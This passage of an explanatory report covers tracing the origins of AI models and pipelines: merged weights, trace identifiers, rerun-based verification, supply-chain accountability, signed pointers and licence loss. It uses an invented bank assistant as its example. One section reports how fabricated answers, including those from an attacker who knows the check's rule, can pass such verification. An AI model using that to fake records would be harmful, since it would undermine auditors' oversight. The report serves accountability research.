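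The researchers would compare how many true parents each team found at a fixed false-accusation rate, such as 1 in 10,000. If the team that saw only the models' answers still succeeded at 300% retraining, outsiders could investigate a case like Composer 2 without waiting for a leak. If its success fell sharply at around 33%, testing would stop working roughly where the Commission's threshold begins, which would be a strong argument for compulsory declarations. Distilled students would probably be the hardest to trace for every team except the one with certificates, and a certificate would help only if it identified the model that wrote the training text.

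Testing the critics' prediction would require a recall exercise. Researchers would plant a harmless fault in a dataset, let volunteer companies build several generations of models from it, and then announce the fault. They would count how many affected models the companies could identify and how many the companies withdrew or repaired within 90 days. If companies identified most of the models but left them in use, better lineage records would not solve the problem.

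## Whether origins can still be traced when systems are combined

When operators combine systems, a single answer can depend on several models, programs and companies. Operators may merge the weights of several models into one, or connect separate components, such as a model, a search tool and a filter, in a pipeline. They may also buy parts of the service from other firms or let one AI agent pass work to another.

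| What operators combine | What an investigator has to link | Where the link tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The merged model and each of its parents | A record or test that allows for only one parent |
| Components in a pipeline | The entries about one request in several logs | A component that does not pass on the request's identifier |
| Firms or agents | Records that different organisations hold | A firm that cannot see the next firm's records |

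### Several parents in one set of weights

Suppose the bank has a second model, complaints-ft-1, which it fine-tuned from the same base model on complaint letters. It merges the two, giving mortgage-ft-3 a share of 60%. Here are two of the billions of weights, with invented values:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| mortgage-ft-3 | 0.540 | 0.200 |
| complaints-ft-1 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
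| Merged model | 0.524 | 0.224 |

The first merged weight is 0.6 × 0.540 + 0.4 × 0.500 = 0.524. If the bank later learned that it had no right to use the complaint letters, it would need a record of both parent models to know that the merged model was affected.

PROV and Hugging Face's metadata both allow a model to have several parents, but people who study lineage often keep only one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps the parent with the most downloads to avoid counting the same merged model several times. That is reasonable for statistics, but a recall based on such data would miss merged models that inherited a fault from a discarded parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recovers family trees from models' outputs, and these trees give each model a single parent.

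Tests that compare two models at a time have a similar problem. The test by Nikolić and colleagues identifies a model as a parent only if it matches the suspect better than every control model does. An investigator who did not know about the merge might use mortgage-ft-3 as a control while testing complaints-ft-1. The test would then probably fail to identify complaints-ft-1 as a parent, because the merged model is closer to mortgage-ft-3, its larger parent. An extended version tests whether a model derives from any member of a set of candidates, but a positive result does not show how many of them are parents.

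Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for a list of ancestors instead:

1. Measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's.
2. Check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally distant.
3. If it is, move it to the list of ancestors and repeat the check on the rest.
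4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 models. But these ancestors were parents and grandparents in chains of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for merged models.

Researchers have tested merged models directly in a few cases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared EvoLLM-JP-7B with the three models its makers had merged and found similarity scores well above 0.5 for all three. However, all three are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so another model tuned from Mistral-7B might score just as high without having been part of the merge.

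### Recovering the recipe

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, avoid this difficulty by subtracting the shared base model first. In the bank's example, that leaves:

| Difference from the base model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage-ft-3 | 0.040 | 0 |
| complaints-ft-1 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Merged model | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Dividing 0.024 by 0.040 gives mortgage-ft-3's share, 0.6, and dividing 0.024 by 0.060 gives the other share, 0.4. In real models, both parents change most of the weights, so a program looks for the shares that fit best in

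*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀),

where *y* is a sample of about 500,000 of the merged model's weights, *x*₀ and *x*ᵢ are the matching weights of the base model and parent *i*, and βᵢ is that parent's share. Without the subtraction, the parents are so alike that many different mixtures fit almost equally well. The program reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model that takes up about 15 GB.

The makers of Monarch-7B had published its recipe, a mixture of three parent models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program estimated the weights as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous" because the mixture accounted for only 22% of the difference that the best single parent left unexplained. Bin Adil and Aamir require 30% before they call a model a merge, since adding an irrelevant sibling model can account for about 25% by chance.

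The method needs a complete list of candidates. For AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from Monarch-7B, the program gave the true parent a share of 100% when the list included it. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the program gave 44% to a grandparent, which did not match any recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on only three published models. It also requires the weights of the merged model and every candidate, so an outsider could not use it on a merged model that a company runs on its own servers.

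### One identifier for each request

Most of BankGPT's other parts are separate programs with their own logs. To connect the entries, the first program that receives a customer's question can give it a random trace identifier. Every later component writes the identifier in its log and passes it on with its own requests. Engineers already do this for ordinary web services. The result for the conversation on 27 May might look like this:

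| Component | Entry in its own log |
|---|---|
| Input filter | 7f3a: question allowed |
| Catalogue search | 7f3a: returned rate sheet 12 |
| Language model | 7f3a: mortgage-ft-3 with template P-8 |
| Affordability calculator | (no identifier): limit of €185,000 |
| Output filter | 7f3a: answer allowed |

The reviewers have to guess which of the calculator's entries belongs to this customer. If the calculator also serves the bank's website and handles 20 requests a second, and its clock may be a second fast or slow, about 40 entries could match the customer's request by time. A component that drops the identifier also breaks the link to everything it calls. If the calculator fetched the customer's credit record from another program, that program would have no identifier to log either.

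The identifiers in the audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues refer to a model, dataset or deployment, so thousands of conversations share them. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that systems with search tools and decision layers will need compatible record formats and a way to match events across these components.

If an agent divides a task among three others, all their log entries can carry the same trace identifier, but a reviewer also needs to know which agent asked which to do what. Each entry should also record the step that triggered it. An agent may save a note and act on it the next day, in what looks like a new request. Unless the agent saves the identifier with the note, the log will not connect the action to its origin.

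Small gaps add up here just as they do in a family tree of models. If each of five components keeps a usable record of 90% of requests, and the failures are independent, the whole chain is complete for

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of requests. To have complete records for 90% of requests with five components, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Failures are often not independent, though. If all five components failed on the same requests, for example because they shared one logging service, the chain would be complete 90% of the time. If they never failed on the same request, the figure would be only 50%.

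### Checking a pipeline by running it again

Complete records can still contain a false answer. Investigators could rerun the pipeline to check, but even a single model may word its answer differently each time, so they need a rule for how much difference to accept. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how much the result of such a check depends on that rule.

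The test pipeline had three stages: a language model that answered general-knowledge questions, a search through ten paragraphs per question, and a tool that fetched a random number. Each stage wrote to a public blockchain the hashes of its input, output and context, and of the rule for later checks. Each entry also had an identifier computed from the workflow, the stage's position and the input. The blockchain accepted only one entry per identifier from each operator, so an operator could not file two versions of an answer under the same identifier.

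Anyone who doubts a recorded answer can rerun the stage several times and use a program to measure how far each new answer is in meaning from the recorded one, where 0 means the program treats the two texts as identical. The check accepts the recorded answer if the median distance is no higher than a threshold. Alimoğlu first used a fixed threshold of 0.608, which had worked best on a separate set of honest answers and answers to other questions. With this threshold, the check accepted 27 of 29 invented answers to the right question.

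More reruns did not help. The invented answers were typically 0.24 away from the reruns, and repeating the measurement only confirms that 0.24 is below 0.608. Alimoğlu then computed a new threshold for each answer from the reruns themselves,

threshold = μ + σ,

where μ is the average distance between pairs of reruns and σ is the standard deviation of those distances. If the reruns are 0.10 apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.14, and an answer at 0.24 fails.

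| Recorded answer | Correct verdicts, fixed threshold | Correct verdicts, threshold from reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Copied from another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Invented for the same question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Invented by an attacker who knows the new rule | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

These figures are for five reruns. With only three reruns, the new rule rejected three of the 15 honest answers, because so few reruns give a poor estimate of the normal spread. A lower fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have caught only nine of the 29 inventions without rejecting an honest answer. The operator must also commit to the rule before seeing the output, but the system does not enforce this.

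Passing the check makes an answer plausible, but does not prove that the pipeline produced it. One invented answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance was only 0.115, and both rules accepted it. If someone changed "fixed rate" to "variable rate" in BankGPT's log, the check might well miss the change. The check also reuses the stored random number, so it cannot establish that the outside service supplied it. The pipeline called outside services for the model and the random number, but it ran as a single process, so the experiment did not test stages run by separate operators.

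### The accountability horizon

The bank can order its own engineers to pass on identifiers, but it has less influence over other firms. Suppose it had bought BankGPT from a software vendor, and BankGPT sent each question to a model provider that rented servers from a cloud company. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the point beyond which a firm cannot see the other participants the accountability horizon. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with.

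```
bank --> vendor --> model provider --> cloud company
         known      perhaps known      often unknown
```

The provider may not know that a bank is using its model for mortgage advice, and the bank may not know how the provider trained and tested the model, so neither has enough information to assess the risk properly. Firms also can't tell which records to keep if they don't know who might later ask them to account for their part. The chain of suppliers may also change between requests, for example if the vendor sends some questions to a different provider.

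*Position is Power* (2025) points out, for example, that each organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions to the model (a system prompt) and generally sees only its own. The bank's log could contain template P-8 in full but omit a line from the vendor telling the assistant always to name a product. Reviewers who tested P-8 against P-7 would then be testing only part of the instructions.

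Cobbe, Veale and Singh suggest several ways for organisations to learn about more of the supply chain. AI providers could ask customers what they intend to do with a model, as banks must ask about their customers' business, but this would reveal only another step or two of the chain. Laws could require firms to disclose their arrangements with one another. EU data protection law already gives people a right to learn who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know can name categories of recipients instead, so its limited knowledge of the chain weakens this right too. In November 2026, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* described the evidence on relationships between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

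### Signed pointers

Firms have good reasons not to open their logs to one another, including trade secrets and customers' privacy. Ojewale and colleagues propose that they exchange signed pointers instead. A pointer gives the location of an entry in a firm's private log, along with a few details that are safe to share. The vendor might send the bank this one with each answer (the details are invented, and the trace identifier is an addition to their proposal):

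```
store_uri:      vendor-log-store
log_id:         assistant-2026
event_id:       evt-88213
trace_id:       7f3a
model_version:  provider-model-4.1
prompt_hash:    19ce...
attestation:    vendor's prompt approved on 2 May
signature:      (made with the vendor's key)
```

An auditor working for the bank would do the following:

1. Check the signature with the vendor's public key.
2. Compare the trace identifier and the time with the bank's own entry for the conversation.
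3. If the vendor's prompt becomes important, ask to see it, compute its hash and compare the result with the pointer.

The first two steps need no access to the vendor's log. In the third, the vendor could refuse to show the prompt, but the auditor would notice if it substituted a milder one. The vendor's entry could also contain a pointer from the model provider, which would let an authorised auditor follow the chain further than the bank can see.

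Even with a valid signature, the vendor can name the wrong model version, or delete the entry after six months so that the pointer no longer leads to a record. Unlike receipts signed by the receiving service, pointers can also cover approvals and tests inside a firm, but only if the firm chooses to issue them. Ojewale and colleagues report no trial of pointers between companies, and they leave secure logs with many contributors to future work.

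### How licence terms get lost

Licences are a rough test of how well information is passed between makers. They are public and usually short, and many require anyone who builds on a work to pass certain terms on.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For the other 87,639 chains, the paper measured how often the dataset's type of licence reached the application. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, did so in 95.1% of cases, while every type with stronger conditions did so in less than 7%. Share-alike licences, which require new versions to carry the same terms, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7%.

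The 95.1% is probably weak evidence that developers take care to pass on permissive terms, because many choose a permissive licence for their own software anyway and the study counts a coincidental match as survival. The low figures are more informative. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence that prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence. The study compared licence labels rather than legal rights, so a missing label is not always a breach. It also covered only models whose makers named their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

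Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, searched GitHub for programs that load models from Hugging Face, extracted the models' names from the code, and followed the metadata back to base models and datasets. This linked 12,180 software repositories to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. They checked 50 of the links between programs and models by hand, and all were correct. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct at least the open part of a chain when the code and metadata contain the names of the models and datasets.

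Of 68,778 chains, 52% contained at least one licence conflict, and 35.4% of all items had no declared licence. The 52% may be too high as a measure of legal trouble, because the method counts missing licences and small differences between MIT and Apache-2.0, two common permissive licences, as conflicts. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11, denied nine and had not responded to the other 40.

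A better format would not have prevented most of these losses. Jewitt and colleagues note that the bill-of-materials formats SPDX and CycloneDX can already represent the whole chain. But nothing fills them in automatically, and a developer who drops a restriction rarely faces immediate consequences.

### Shared formats or one answerable party

Some lawyers would therefore make one party liable for the whole system. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, a review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's work notes that the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm without proof that it was at fault. BankGPT's customer could then claim from the bank without finding out whether the vendor's prompt or the provider's model caused the bad advice. The bank would also have a strong reason to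 buy only from suppliers that provide usable records.

But the bank may be unable to get those records or correct the fault. Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out that large AI providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and that usually no single firm controls the entire chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fairer to the bank, but working out each firm's share would require good records from all of them.

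The two approaches can be combined by having the bank compensate the customer first and then recover the money from whichever supplier was responsible. It remains uncertain whether firms would keep good enough shared records without such pressure.

A trial could answer this by varying the two remedies separately. Researchers would recruit groups of firms to build the same assistant from separate parts, and assign each group at random to one of four arrangements:

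| | No firm answers for the whole | One firm answers for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own kind of records | Group A | Group B |
| Shared format, trace identifiers and signed pointers | Group C | Group D |

The researchers would plant faults in prompts, documents and merged models, including some that appear only when two harmless parts are combined. Any firm found responsible would lose part of its payment, which would give firms a realistic reason to leave fields blank. Outside investigators would then try to trace each fault. The researchers would measure how often the investigators found the true source or blamed the wrong firm, and how long repair and compensation took.

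If Group C did about as well as Group D, shared formats would be enough. If investigators in Group C kept finding blank fields that firms in Group D had filled in, regulators would have good reason to make one party answerable. And if the answerable firms paid promptly but could not get their suppliers to fix the faults, the law would have to cover the suppliers too.
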